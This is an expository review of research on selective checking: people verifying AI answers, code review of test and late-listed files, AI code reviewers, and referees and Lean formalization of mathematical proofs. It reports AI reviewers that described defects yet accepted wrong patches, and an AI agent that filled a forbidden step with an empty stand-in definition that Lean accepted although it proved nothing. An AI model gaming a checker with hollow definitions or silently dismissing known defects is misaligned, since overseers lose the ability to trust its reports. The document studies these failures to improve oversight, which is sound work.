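The evidence therefore reasonably supports showing people the original text, at least for simple facts. When the answers were lists or summaries, people given the three paragraphs were less accurate than those given the full article, though this could be due to chance. Excerpts also do little to help people notice omissions. The software chose paragraphs by comparing them with the AI's answer, so it would not favour one about something the answer left out.

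The evidence for displaying assumptions is weaker. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. In the third study, a participant learned from the new interface that the agent had picked the most common breed of dog when other breeds were possible. Such a list shows choices that would otherwise be hidden in the log, including some that a checklist written beforehand could not anticipate. But the interface that displayed assumptions did not help people catch more errors. The list can also be incomplete, and two participants became suspicious when it was short.

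The lists that helped the AI judges differ from this interface in two ways that may matter. The model that drew up the facts was not given the note, whereas the ticks in the interface repeated what the agent had logged. The judge also had to give a verdict on every fact. When Fox and colleagues gave a judge the list but asked only for a single overall score, the improvement was about a third as large.

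*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with people on 122 questions about which an AI model was unsure. Seeing the model's two leading answers raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right, but by only 5 points, which could be chance, where it was wrong. People who answered parts of the question without seeing the model's answers showed no such pattern, but where the model was right, their accuracy was 25 points lower than that of people who saw its two leading answers.

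## Code review: test files, late files and low-level detail

Code review leaves better records of selective checking than most other kinds of review. Someone who wants to change a shared program usually opens a *pull request*, which lists the changed files and shows the old and new lines. Colleagues read it, attach *review comments* to particular lines, and then approve the change or ask for corrections. Many open-source projects publish these records, so researchers can see which files received comments across hundreds of thousands of changes.

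Comments are a rougher measure of attention than the clicks the Berlin researchers logged. A comment shows that someone looked at the file, but a reviewer may read a file carefully and leave no comments because nothing was wrong. A reviewer can also comment on the indentation without thinking about the logic.

### Test files come second

Large programs usually have *production code*, which does the work for users, and *test code*, which runs the production code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Users never run the tests, so a reviewer short of time has an obvious reason to consider them less important.

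Spadini and colleagues (2018) studied more than 300,000 reviews from the open-source projects Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt. They found that test files were no less prone to defects than production files, but reviewers discussed them much less. All three used Gerrit, a platform on which every change has to pass review. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis for six projects on GitHub, where review is often optional.

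Both teams compared the odds that a file receives a comment. In GitHub pull requests that contained both production and test code, 35.9 per cent of the production files and 26.7 per cent of the test files received at least one comment. The odds are 0.560 (35.9/64.1) for production files and 0.364 for test files, a ratio of 1.54, where 1 would mean equal attention.

| | Gerrit (2018) | GitHub (2026) |
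|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, changes with both kinds of file | 1.90 | 1.54 |
| Comments per production file in these changes | 3.00 | 1.54 |
| Comments per test file in these changes | 1.27 | 0.86 |
| Odds ratio, changes with only one kind | 0.86 | 1.05 |

The last row suggests that reviewers consider tests worth reviewing. When a change contained only tests, reviewers commented on them about as readily as on production code, and slightly more readily on Gerrit. Reviewers gave tests less attention than production code when they had to divide their time between the two. Koopman's rule would divide the time this way if tests had a lower weight. But tests were just as likely to contain defects, so only a difference in harm could justify the lower weight.

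Tests are also harder to review. The 12 developers whom Spadini and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked context and couldn't easily move between a test and the code it tests. Time pressure and managers' incentives discouraged thorough reviews too.

Sun and colleagues then compared the year before and the year after each project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests automatically on every pull request. After adoption, the median share of test files with a comment and the median number of comments per test file were both zero, so in a typical pull request that changed tests, nobody commented on any of them.

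Comments on tests fell significantly in Pandas and Spark, but in Flink, VS Code and TensorFlow the medians were at or near zero throughout. Across all six projects, attention did not shift significantly from tests towards production code. The shift was significant only when the researchers left out VS Code, where 236 of 24,796 comments concerned a test file. Without VS Code, the odds ratio rose by about 39 per cent when projects adopted the service. Leaving out an outlier after seeing the result weakens the evidence. Three of the projects also adopted the service between August and November 2019, so the following year overlapped with the start of the pandemic.

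If reviewers looked less closely at the tests because they trusted automatic checks, that trust was misplaced. Automatic checks show only that the production code agrees with the tests, so they can pass even when the tests are wrong or check nothing.

Sun and colleagues also classified 770 comments on test files. More than half suggested improvements to tests that already worked, and 5.5 per cent pointed out defects, compared with 9 per cent on Gerrit. About 28 of the comments on defects predated automatic checks and 14 came after, though the overall mix of topics did not change significantly.

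### When tests decide what counts as correct

When people accept code because it passes its tests, their decision depends on the tests being right. Several of the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed already accepted AI-written code on this basis. Benchmarks for AI coding agents are designed to do the same, and they show how much can depend on a test that few people have read closely.

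SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems that users reported on GitHub. An AI agent writes a *patch*, a set of changes meant to solve the problem, and the patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. These tests come from the pull requests in which the projects' developers fixed the same problems, and people screened them for fairness. A later project called SWE-ABS generated stronger tests for the benchmark. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 19.78 per cent of the 30 best agents' previously passing patches failed the stronger tests. If all those failures were real, an agent that appeared to solve 75 per cent of the problems would have solved about 60 per cent.

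Not all of them were real, because a test can also be too strict. The makers of SWE-ABS inspected all 500 problems by hand and repaired tests in 53 of them that were too closely tied to the official fix. Shen and colleagues found more such tests when they rechecked 90 patches for Django, a framework for building websites. The stronger tests had rejected 60 of these patches, but eight of the 60 turned out to be correct. Seven had failed because a test insisted on a detail that the problem report never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the eighth had failed because the test itself was broken. Three of the 30 patches that had passed every test turned out to be wrong. (AI models did much of this rechecking, and the first author made the final decisions after the main results were in.)

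The developers who first approved the original tests may have done nothing wrong. They had the fix in front of them, and each test only had to confirm that it worked. They had no reason to consider whether the test could also distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones among patches its author never imagined, which is how the benchmark uses it. There, one weak test can let through a wrong patch from every agent that attempts the problem.

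### Files at the end of the list

Some files also get less attention because they come late in the list, regardless of their importance. GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a pull request alphabetically, and many reviewers start at the top.

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues collected 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files later in the list received fewer comments. This remained true after they controlled for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. The last control matters because tests often come last in alphabetical order. Their published coefficients imply that moving a file from the start of the list to the end lowers its odds of receiving a comment by about 29 per cent, while being a test lowers them by about half.

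Later files might contain less to comment on. To find out whether position affects the errors people catch, Fregnan and colleagues had 106 participants, most of them software developers, review a change of five short files. The first and last files each contained a planted error. One was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10 per cent off, but the code gave the discount only to levels above 2. The other was a missing "break" command in a list of shipping rates, which made the program apply a second surcharge to British orders. Roughly half of the participants saw the discount error first and the shipping error last, and the rest saw them in the reverse order.

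| Seeded error | Found when first | Found when last |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The probability of finding the error in the discount rule fell from 61 to 36 per cent when its file came last. This is a drop of about 41 per cent in the probability and 64 per cent in the odds. For the missing "break", the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

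The two errors take different kinds of reading to find. Many programmers look for a missing "break" out of habit, and one participant who found it mentioned having made the same mistake. To find the faulty discount rule, a reviewer has to read the documentation, work out what the code does at level 2 and notice that the two don't match. This takes concentration, and reviewers may have less of it by the fifth file.

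Most participants who overlooked the error in the last file probably had it on screen at some point. The last file was visible for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 minutes for the first. Many of these participants therefore probably looked at the code without noticing the error, although some may not have read the file while it was visible.

The escape chance in the formula for expected loss was 39 per cent when the error was in one position and 64 per cent when the same error, in the same code, was in the other. When Fregnan and colleagues asked afterwards, 77 of the 106 participants did not believe that position had affected their chance of finding the discount error.

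### Do late files cause more trouble later?

If reviewers overlook more errors in late files, those files should need more repairs afterwards. Rahman, Codabux and Roy tested this in *Does Order Matter?* (2026), using 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. They found a small difference. The share of files involved in a later bug fix rose from 56.7 per cent for files in first position to 61.5 per cent for files in thirtieth.

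Their measure of missed bugs is coarse. For each file, they looked at the next pull request that changed it. If the description of any change to the file in that request contained a word such as "bug", "fix", "error" or "crash", they counted the file as having contained a hidden bug when reviewers approved the earlier request. But the bug may have been in the file for years, or in a part that the earlier request never touched. A bug that surfaced two requests later would not count. The measure labels 57 per cent of all files as buggy, which is implausibly high for a rate of errors that reviewers overlooked.

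The effect is also very small. Files with a later bug fix had an average position of 8.95, compared with 8.58 for the others. The difference is 0.044 standard deviations, and even 0.2 is usually considered small.

Some of the rise may come from the size of the pull request rather than the position of the file. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the averages for later positions come from larger requests. The rate of later bug fixes also varied with size. It was above 60 per cent for requests with two or three files, 35.1 per cent for those with ten, and above 59 per cent for those with more than twenty. The low rate for ten-file requests lowers the average for the first ten positions but not for later ones, so position would appear to matter somewhat even if it made no difference within any single request.

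The number of files in a pull request had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7 per cent. At that rate, a file in a 20-file request has 60 per cent lower odds of a comment than one in a 10-file request. The part that reviewers pass over grows as the work gets longer, as it does in Bańka and Chudziak's calculations for documents. AI systems make long pull requests easy to produce.

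Rahman and colleagues recommend changing how review tools present files. A tool could group files that depend on each other, place each test next to the code it tests, or start with the files that seem riskiest. Developers would probably welcome this, since only 10.2 per cent of the 1,355 developers in an earlier survey by the same team considered alphabetical order the best choice.

The drawback of putting risky files first is that the files someone judged unimportant come last, when reviewers are likely to be tired. If that judgement is wrong, this order makes the mistake worse, whereas alphabetical order doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of risk. Shuffling the files for each reviewer would spread the inattention more evenly, and two reviewers would rarely have the same file last.

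Another suggestion is a *coverage indicator* that would show which files a reviewer has opened, commented on or left untouched. It could expose unexamined files before anyone approves the change, but it would not help with errors like the faulty discount rule, which people overlooked with the file open. It might also make reviewers too confident, as the green ticks may have done for people checking a web agent's log. Rahman and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

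### A shift to higher-level concerns

AI-written code has changed what reviewers look for. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71 per cent agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 per cent disagreed.

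One explanation for the shift is that AI tools may now catch wrong variable names, unhandled cases and similar slips before a person sees the code, which leaves people more time to consider whether the change solves the right problem. If so, the tools have already checked the low-level steps that reviewers pass over. Most of the developers who answered questions about using AI for review were pleased with it, and 78 per cent thought it had improved the quality of their reviews.

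The other explanation is that reviewers can no longer keep up. Sixty per cent said oversized pull requests had become more common since people began writing code with AI, and 13 per cent said less common. Forty-seven per cent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and 19 per cent said they did so less often. One developer who now reviews more pull requests "on the top level" said, "I need to pick what I'll focus on." On this view, reviewers skip details because they lack time, whether or not anything else has checked them.

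Both explanations can be true, even for the same person on different days. Either way, the developers' answers about subtly incorrect code are a reason to worry about the details. Twenty-seven per cent came across such code in at least half of the pull requests or review situations they were asked to consider. Among those who could compare, 40 per cent saw it more often than before AI and 26 per cent less often. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed the reported problem but damaged the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team noticed only after accepting the change.

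AI reviewers don't reliably catch what people leave to them. Fifty-four per cent of the developers said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. Developers who used AI for review also found it no easier to keep up with the volume, though this may be because the busiest reviewers were the first to try it.

Because of AI, reviewers have also lost a clue about which code is likely to be wrong. They used to read a reliable colleague's code less closely, but now they often can't tell how much of a change the colleague wrote or even read. One interviewee now reviews every pull request as closely as an intern's. Another checks "every conditional" in code that a person wrote. A third said that knowing AI had written a whole change would make them also ask whether it was the right change. The faulty discount rule was an error in a conditional, so a reviewer who checks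 only the purpose of AI-written code would probably overlook a similar error.

Newman and colleagues surveyed developers about their perceptions, and only about 9 per cent of those invited responded. They didn't count the errors that got through, so the survey can't show whether the shift has made the software worse.

### AI reviewers that describe a defect and accept it

Shen and colleagues had AI reviewers check their 90 Django patches. The reviewers were three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku), each run at three levels of effort, and they could read the whole program and run tests. After the recheck, 55 of the patches counted as wrong, and the reviewers accepted between 45 and 78 per cent of these, depending on the model and the effort. They accepted fewer wrong patches at higher effort. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67 per cent at low effort and 45 per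 cent at high effort.

The reviewers accepted a wrong patch 290 times. In 111 of these cases, the reviewer described the defect that made the patch wrong but dismissed it, and in another 64 the reviewer did the same with part of the defect. At high effort, for example, Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches and named the defect in 16 of them. The AI reviewer in Lijo's experiment corrected every error it saw, but it only had to compare two numbers. Shen and colleagues' reviewers also had to decide whether a difference mattered, because they were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect of some consequence.

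The reviewers may often have decided correctly. Another AI model judged whether each problem report called for the behaviour that the patch got wrong. It found that the report clearly did for only 6 of the 55 patches and did not for 32, while most of the others were unclear. Across all models and levels of effort, the reviewers accepted the patch 31 per cent of the time when the report required the behaviour and 65 per cent when it did not. Some of the 111 dismissals were therefore probably reasonable readings of an incomplete request. An AI model also decided which reviews had named a defect, and no person checked its decisions. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses an AI reviewer in this way.

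Even a reasonable decision to dismiss a defect can cause trouble if nobody is told about it. A team that lets an AI reviewer decide which patches to accept may see only the word "pass" and not read the comment describing the defect. Reading the concerns attached to accepted patches would take far less time than reviewing the code again, and someone who knows what the software is for could overrule the AI reviewer's judgement of what matters. This would not catch every defect, because in 106 of the 290 cases the review raised no concern.

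### Security defects that reviewers missed

Human reviewers also miss some kinds of error much more than others. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in which reviewers caught a security defect with 374 in which they missed one that was found later. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source version of the operating system on Google's Chromebooks.

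| Type of defect | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Faulty coordination of parallel processes | 109 | 13 |
| Incorrect calculation, such as a buffer size | 65 | 17 |
| Missing or faulty check of input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

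Reviewers tended to catch defects that they could recognise from a few lines of code. To find the defects they missed, they would usually have had to run the program or understand a much larger part of it. A function that fails to check its input can look tidy, and only someone who knows where the input comes from will see that a check is missing. Such defects are often omissions, as when the web agent never scrolled down to some of the recipes.

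The balance between caught and escaped defects in the table depends partly on how Paul and colleagues searched, so the numbers are not catch rates. They found the caught defects by searching review comments for 105 keywords, and the escaped ones in the project's list of known bugs. Some of the keywords, such as "deadlock" and "strcpy" (a dangerous function), name the kinds of defect that reviewers seemed to catch most reliably. Defects reported as security bugs are also likely to be more serious than the average defect that a reviewer spotted early. The contrast between the top and bottom of the table is probably too large for these biases to explain all of it.

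If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that the worst errors go unnoticed in low-level detail, since the reviewers handled much of the detail well and had trouble with context. This makes the shift that Newman and colleagues describe look more promising, provided that AI tools catch the errors visible in a few lines and people use the time saved to trace how the parts of a program interact. Tracing those interactions is not quite the same as thinking about design and intent, because a change with a sensible purpose and a good design can still lack an input check.

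Paul and colleagues also found that reviewers were more likely to miss a defect when the change was spread over many directories, which fits with context being important. They were more likely to catch one when the change was meant to fix a bug, perhaps because knowing about a bug made them more careful. Surprisingly, reviewers who had done more reviews missed more defects. They may have been reviewing harder changes, or too many changes.

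### Does more review mean fewer defects?

If errors are more common where nobody looks, code that receives more review should have fewer defects later. The evidence for this is mixed. McIntosh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that software quality was correlated with *review coverage*, the share of changes that go through review. In the Chromium OS study, longer reviews caught more security defects, but the number of reviewers made no significant difference.

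Rahman and colleagues' own data show the opposite. Files that later needed a bug fix had 17 per cent higher odds of having received a comment, after the researchers adjusted for pull request size. Reviewers probably comment more on complicated files, which break more often, so comments could prevent many defects and still be most common on the files with the most defects left.

The same problem affects the more favourable results, because a team that reviews more of its changes may also write better code before review. None of these studies chose files for close review at random, which would be needed to separate the effect of review from the reasons for it.

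## Mathematical proofs: what referees skip and what proof checkers find

A referee reads a mathematical proof selectively before a journal accepts it. A program can later check every inference in the same proof, including those the referee skipped, which allows a comparison that is hard to make in code review. AI systems have recently made such checks practical for ordinary research papers, so we can now see where some of the errors were.

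A proof fails if any inference it uses is false, whereas the street-lamp estimate could be somewhat wrong about the disposal fee and still support the council's decision. Even if the proof fails, the theorem may still be true, and someone can often repair the argument.

### How referees read

For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) conducted 95 interviews, 87 of them with editors of mathematics journals, and collected about a hundred referee reports. Editors usually ask for only one report on a proof, because checking it takes so much work that a second referee seems wasteful. A report takes a day or two on average, though some referees spend fifty hours or more.

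Many of the interviewees said they look for the outline of the argument and then for its difficult steps, rather than reading the paper line by line. Someone who has worked on a famous problem may open a 70-page paper at page 37, because the difficulty has to be there. Referees also slow down when a result seems too strong for the method, or when the writing suddenly becomes less detailed. They give plausible parts less attention, or none. One referee, who had read the first part of a 34-page paper closely, admitted, "I simply believed the second part because it was very plausible."

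Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*. One said he doesn't always follow every step, even as a referee. He finds the big idea and asks whether it would work, and if it does, he expects the details to work too. Two others said they don't check published proofs for correctness because they assume that a proof in a journal is correct. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study hold the author responsible for correctness, and a few of them complained that young authors leave it to the referee. Everyone involved can therefore believe that someone else has checked the proof.

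When referees skip a step, it is usually because the step seems routine rather than unimportant. They believe they could fill in the argument themselves.

Authors make the same judgement when they write. Mathematicians agree that a proof should leave out routine steps, since a complete one would be too long to follow, and they mark the gaps with phrases such as "it is easy to see that". Referees often ask for more detail and sometimes for less. But as one of Greiffenhagen's interviewees pointed out, an overlooked error must be somewhere the author saw no problem. That may well be a step the author considered obvious, and a referee with the same training may find it obvious too. Both can then miss the error, much as the three AI models all missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation.

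### Is one selective referee enough?

Weber and Mejia-Ramos describe a reader's confidence in a proof as the product of the reader's confidence in each inference, so small doubts add up, as they do in a long chain of spreadsheet cells. If a proof has 100 inferences, each 99.5 per cent certain, the chance of at least one error is 39 per cent. Suppose a referee checks the 20 key inferences and catches 60 per cent of the errors there, the rate Panko reports for spreadsheet inspectors. The chance that an error remains falls only to 36 per cent.

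A defender of selective refereeing can reply that errors aren't spread evenly. Suppose each key inference has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong and each of the others 0.1 per cent. Checking the key inferences then reduces the chance that an error remains from 38 to 21 per cent. The argument therefore depends on whether referees know where errors are likely. Greiffenhagen's interviewees think they do, because they know what tends to go wrong in their field.

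The defender can also argue that an error in a detail rarely makes the theorem false. Weber and Mejia-Ramos cite estimates that half of published proofs contain logical errors although most of the theorems are true, and suggest that one might be over 90 per cent confident in a theorem but only 50 per cent confident in its proof. If both figures were right, at most a fifth of the flawed proofs would be for false theorems. But the 50 per cent figure is hardly a measurement. Greiffenhagen quotes the mathematician Philip Davis, who heard it from a journal editor speaking "somewhat in jest".

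Errors can also come to light after publication, usually when someone tries to use the result or prove it another way. The person who finds the error is often the author. Errors in important theorems are more likely to be found this way than errors in obscure ones, because few people read or use the obscure ones. Someone may already have relied on the result by the time the error is found. One interviewee described a student who was finishing a doctorate when the supervisor noticed that the main result couldn't be true. The student's own computations were correct, but they relied on a published paper that contained a mistake.

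Nick Katz listened to Andrew Wiles lecture on his first proof of Fermat's last theorem without noticing anything wrong. As a referee, Katz then spent a summer on the manuscript and kept emailing Wiles about steps he couldn't follow. Wiles answered most of the questions easily, but one exposed a fundamental flaw. Few papers are read this closely. Referees rarely find outright errors. More often they report a gap they can't fill, which the author then has to explain.

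### Checking every inference

*Formalization* means rewriting a proof in a language such as Lean so that a program can check every inference. Lean's small core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from definitions and earlier results. A shared library called Mathlib supplies much of standard mathematics. Anyone who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place, and Lean will mark the proof as incomplete.

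The kernel checks every inference the same way, whether the author devoted a chapter to it or called it obvious. Formalization is therefore the opposite of selective checking as a method of oversight, and much of the work goes into steps the author covered in a few words. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, used a team of AI agents to formalize a paper on sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The proof of one theorem, about 62 lines long, became roughly 84 separate statements in Lean. A step described as "a routine calculation" became about 14 lemmas, and a passage beginning "an induction gives" became 22 statements.

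Omissions are hard for people to notice, and formalization also exposes some of these. If a proof divides by a quantity that might be zero, or treats three of four possible cases, Lean won't accept it until someone deals with the missing case. An omitted case can be large. After mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, one part of the proof turned out to be missing. The gap lasted more than two decades and took a two-volume work to close (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, *FORMATHEORIA*, 2026).

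Until recently, formalizing a single research paper could take an expert weeks. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) used AI agents to check three published statistics papers for $36 to $65 each, and each run took less than three hours. Nie and colleagues' system worked on a much larger scale, writing more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months to cover major parts of the classification.

A recheck of this kind tests a paper only if it follows the paper's own argument. An AI system that finds a different proof shows that the theorem is true, but not whether the referee missed anything. The agents used by She and Wang therefore had to follow the printed proof step by step and record a problem wherever a step failed, instead of working around it.

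### Where the errors were

She and Wang chose three papers whose authors had later published corrections, and gave their system the uncorrected versions. It found the known error in each.

The first paper, by Henzi and Ziegel, compares probability forecasts using e-values. An e-value works like the payoff from a bet of 1. If the hypothesis under test is true, the average payoff is at most 1. One proposition stated that this remains true even if the statistician uses the results to decide when to stop. Its proof treated a bound on the overall average as if it held given everything known at the moment of stopping. That is wrong for forecasts two or more steps ahead. In the system's counterexample, a coin toss determines when to stop. The payoff is 3/2 on one side of the coin and 1 on the other, so the average is 5/4, above the limit of 1.

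The second paper, by Arab, Lando and Oliveira, concerns heavy-tailed distributions. One line in the proof of its main theorem wrongly drops a term that is never positive. Dropping the term can only make the expression larger, but the proof needed it not to increase. The theorem is true, and the system suggested a shorter repair than the authors' own.

The third paper gives conditions under which a widely used sampling method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, converges quickly or fails to. It calls one corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem has a condition on how fast a gradient grows when the distance from the centre doubles. In the corollary's family of distributions, this growth depends on a parameter β. The condition holds only if β is at least 1 + log₂3, or about 2.585, but the corollary covered every β above 2. These numbers follow if doubling the distance multiplies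 the gradient by 2^(β−1) and the condition requires the gradient to at least triple. Tripling the distance instead of doubling it solves the problem, since 3^(β−1) is at least 3 whenever β is at least 2. The authors made this change in September 2026, seven years after the paper appeared.

Other projects found errors without looking for them. Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, formalized the main theorems of seven papers and found a gap in one of them, by Pham, from a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Pham shows how to turn a fractional covering of a family of sets with low total weight into an ordinary covering with low total weight. The proof relies on a lemma described as the "key property" of structures called towers. It shrinks a tower and assumes that the smaller one still meets a requirement the larger one met, which isn't always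 true. A family of eleven sets on 13 points is a counterexample to the lemma as stated, though the theorem may still be true.

Zhang and colleagues found a gap in a 2026 paper that answers and generalizes a question of Erdős and Graham about irrational sums. The proof picks an index R at which a sequence peaks, and then the last earlier index P at which the sequence falls below eⁿ. It then assumes that the sequence is at least eⁿ at every index from P + 1 to R + 1, but the sequence may fall below eⁿ at R. If P is 7 and R is 10, for example, the proof needs the bound at 8, 9, 10 and 11 but doesn't have it at 10. Zhang and colleagues call this step the "analytic heart" of the general theorem. One of their AI agents repaired the gap by changing an earlier lemma.

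Nie and colleagues list hidden assumptions, missing hypotheses, a wrong divisibility condition and an indexing error in the books and papers on finite groups. In one case, their system repeatedly failed to prove a proposition from a book by Bender and Glauberman. A person investigated and found from the book's own proof that an earlier definition contained a misprint.

| Work | Where the error was | What the faulty step looked like | What became of the result |
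|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast comparison | proposition on stopping early | one line of routine manipulation | false for longer forecasts; authors proved a modified version |
| Heavy tails | main theorem | dropped term, inequality the wrong way round | true, with a new step |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | corollary | "a direct consequence" | true, with a changed condition |
| Covering families of sets | lemma called a "key property" | unstated assumption | lemma false, theorem undecided |
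| Irrational sums | "analytic heart" of the general theorem | overlooked boundary case | true, with a changed lemma |
| Finite groups | definition | misprint | corrected from the book's own proof |

A referee would surely have chosen to read the main theorem on heavy tails, Pham's key lemma and the core of the argument about irrational sums closely. These cases count against the thesis that dangerous errors are in the parts reviewers judge unimportant. Within those results, though, the faulty steps were small and looked routine. Whether the table supports the thesis therefore depends on whether we classify whole results or individual lines. A referee who chooses the right lemma but reads it only for the main idea can still miss the error.

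The classification also relies on hindsight, because the people who described the steps already knew the steps were wrong. There is no record of which lines the referees read, so they may have skipped these steps or read them without noticing the errors.

### The errors nobody had reported

She and Wang checked all the numbered results in the first two statistics papers. Their system found nine further problems that no published correction mentions, and they confirmed each one by hand. This is the closest thing here to a full check of what earlier readers overlooked.

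Most of the nine errors were missing conditions at the edge of a definition. One theorem, for example, allows a parameter to equal 1, although its proof works only below 1. Two theorems in the paper on heavy tails were false as printed. One fails if the distribution moves one unit to the right, because the proof wrongly assumes that such a shift makes no difference. None of the nine errors affected a main result, and the authors could fix most of them with a few words.

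This supports the referees' judgement more than it undermines it, because the many errors that nobody had reported did little harm to the papers they were in. They could do more harm to someone who applies one of the false theorems where the missing condition fails.

None of these projects gives an overall error rate. She and Wang chose papers that had known errors and whose proofs relied mostly on material already in Mathlib. They checked only part of the third paper, and they knew about the correction when they chose that part. The AI models may also have seen two of the three corrections in training, although neither appears in the logs. The third came out after the models' training data ended.

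Soltani Moakhar and colleagues found a gap in one of five conference papers. Even if they had chosen the papers at random, the true rate could be from about 4 to 62 per cent. They formalized only the main theorems and what those theorems depended on. Nie and colleagues give examples of defects but no total from which to calculate a rate. Their system resolved most defects automatically and recorded them only in its logs, so the researchers may have overlooked some when they searched the logs afterwards.

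To get a usable error rate, someone would have to draw papers at random from journals, formalize each one in full, following its own proofs, and count the steps as well as the errors. The checking would be affordable at around $50 a paper. The library's limited coverage is a harder problem, because it doesn't yet include every field and the sample would be biased towards mathematics that is easy to formalize.

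### Proofs and translations by AI

Expert grading of AI-written proofs has so far shown more about how many were wrong than where the errors were. Zhang and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's attempt to solve open problems posed by Erdős. Experts marked 200 candidate solutions and judged only 13 (6.5 per cent) "meaningfully correct". Given that wording, some of the others may have been valid but missed the point of the problem. The AI systems were also much weaker than current ones.

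Two of the seven works that Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized are manuscripts that list OpenAI as the only author. One disproves a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane, and the other proves that every network without a bridge can be covered by cycles in a certain way. Both proofs passed a check that covered everything except a few earlier results the system took from the literature, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues report no gap in either. Two proofs are too few for a comparison with human authors, especially since a company is likely to publish only proofs it has already checked carefully.

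The errors AI systems make when they translate proofs into Lean are better documented. For their largest run, Zhang and colleagues had an AI agent classify the problems that held up the work. Of 32 problem areas, six were gaps in the paper being translated, and the other 26 came from the agents' translation. The six gaps were missing arguments rather than false claims, and they occurred where the paper compresses standard material, as in the "routine calculation".

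In the run on irrational sums, by contrast, all 16 problems concerned the two deepest parts of the paper. Most of them were also translation errors. An AI drafter can thus make mistakes both where the human author was brief and where the mathematics is hard. A reviewer who checked only one of these places would have done well on only one of the two papers.

An AI system can also find errors just by reading. When She and Wang gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three statistics papers as plain text, without access to Lean, it classified 21 of 23 results correctly. The same model got 20 right when it worked alone with Lean, while their system of separate drafters and reviewers got all 23. The two Lean setups differed more in the evidence for their verdicts. Six of the 23 verdicts from the model working alone relied on a hidden assumption, relied on a narrower statement presented as the paper's, or had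 no Lean proof, while none of their system's verdicts had these problems.

### What a proof checker leaves unchecked

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that the formal statement matches the paper's intended claim. After formalization, reviewers therefore still have to check the theorem's statement, the definitions it uses and any results assumed without proof.

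A small change in wording can make a statement trivial, and Lean would accept a proof of either version. One of She and Wang's test papers states that there is a constant C such that p(1 − p)/n is at most C/n for every n, which is true with C = 1/4. If a translator chooses n first and then C, C can differ for each n, and the statement no longer implies anything about how fast the quantity shrinks.

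Lean's conventions can also mislead. To avoid undefined expressions, Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … is therefore 0 in Lean, and a theorem stating that some sum is at most 1.5 holds automatically whenever the sum diverges. Zhang and colleagues' agents wrote such a statement for one of the Erdős problems and had to add the condition that the sum converges, which a human reader would have assumed.

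Definitions can also be empty. When Zhang and colleagues tried to formalize OpenAI's result on distances in the plane, Mathlib lacked most of the number theory the result needs. Their rules forbade the agents to assume any result without proof, so an agent invented an empty stand-in for a number field and filled the key step with placeholder values. Lean accepted this, although it proved nothing. The project stalled only because later steps needed properties that the stand-in didn't have. If the definition had come at the end of the argument, no later step would have exposed it.

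Soltani Moakhar and colleagues formalized the same result by allowing *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Their system turned two results from earlier papers into axioms, and the researchers compared both with the originals. An axiom is more transparent than a hollow definition, but someone still has to check it by other means. A false axiom is worse than a gap because it can make anything provable. In She and Wang's work, a reviewing agent rejected a draft that included an assumption from outside the paper. The assumption was false as written and would have made the main theorem meaningless. Their system states every unproved input as a condition of the theorem, so readers can see what the result depends on.

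The projects also check statements and definitions directly. Nie and colleagues have a separate AI reviewer compare each translation with the source. In one part of their project, the reviewers sent back 11 of 14 sections after the first review, even though Lean had accepted the code. In a trial with ten items, six translations were correct without review, nine with review, and all ten with improved review instructions.

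Soltani Moakhar and colleagues remove the drafter's comments from the code before the reviewers see it, so that the drafter's explanation of what the code is supposed to mean can't influence them. Some of the reviewers translate the Lean version back into ordinary language before anyone compares it with the original. The system also tests each new definition by trying to prove well-known facts about it, which would probably fail if the definition were hollow or mistaken.

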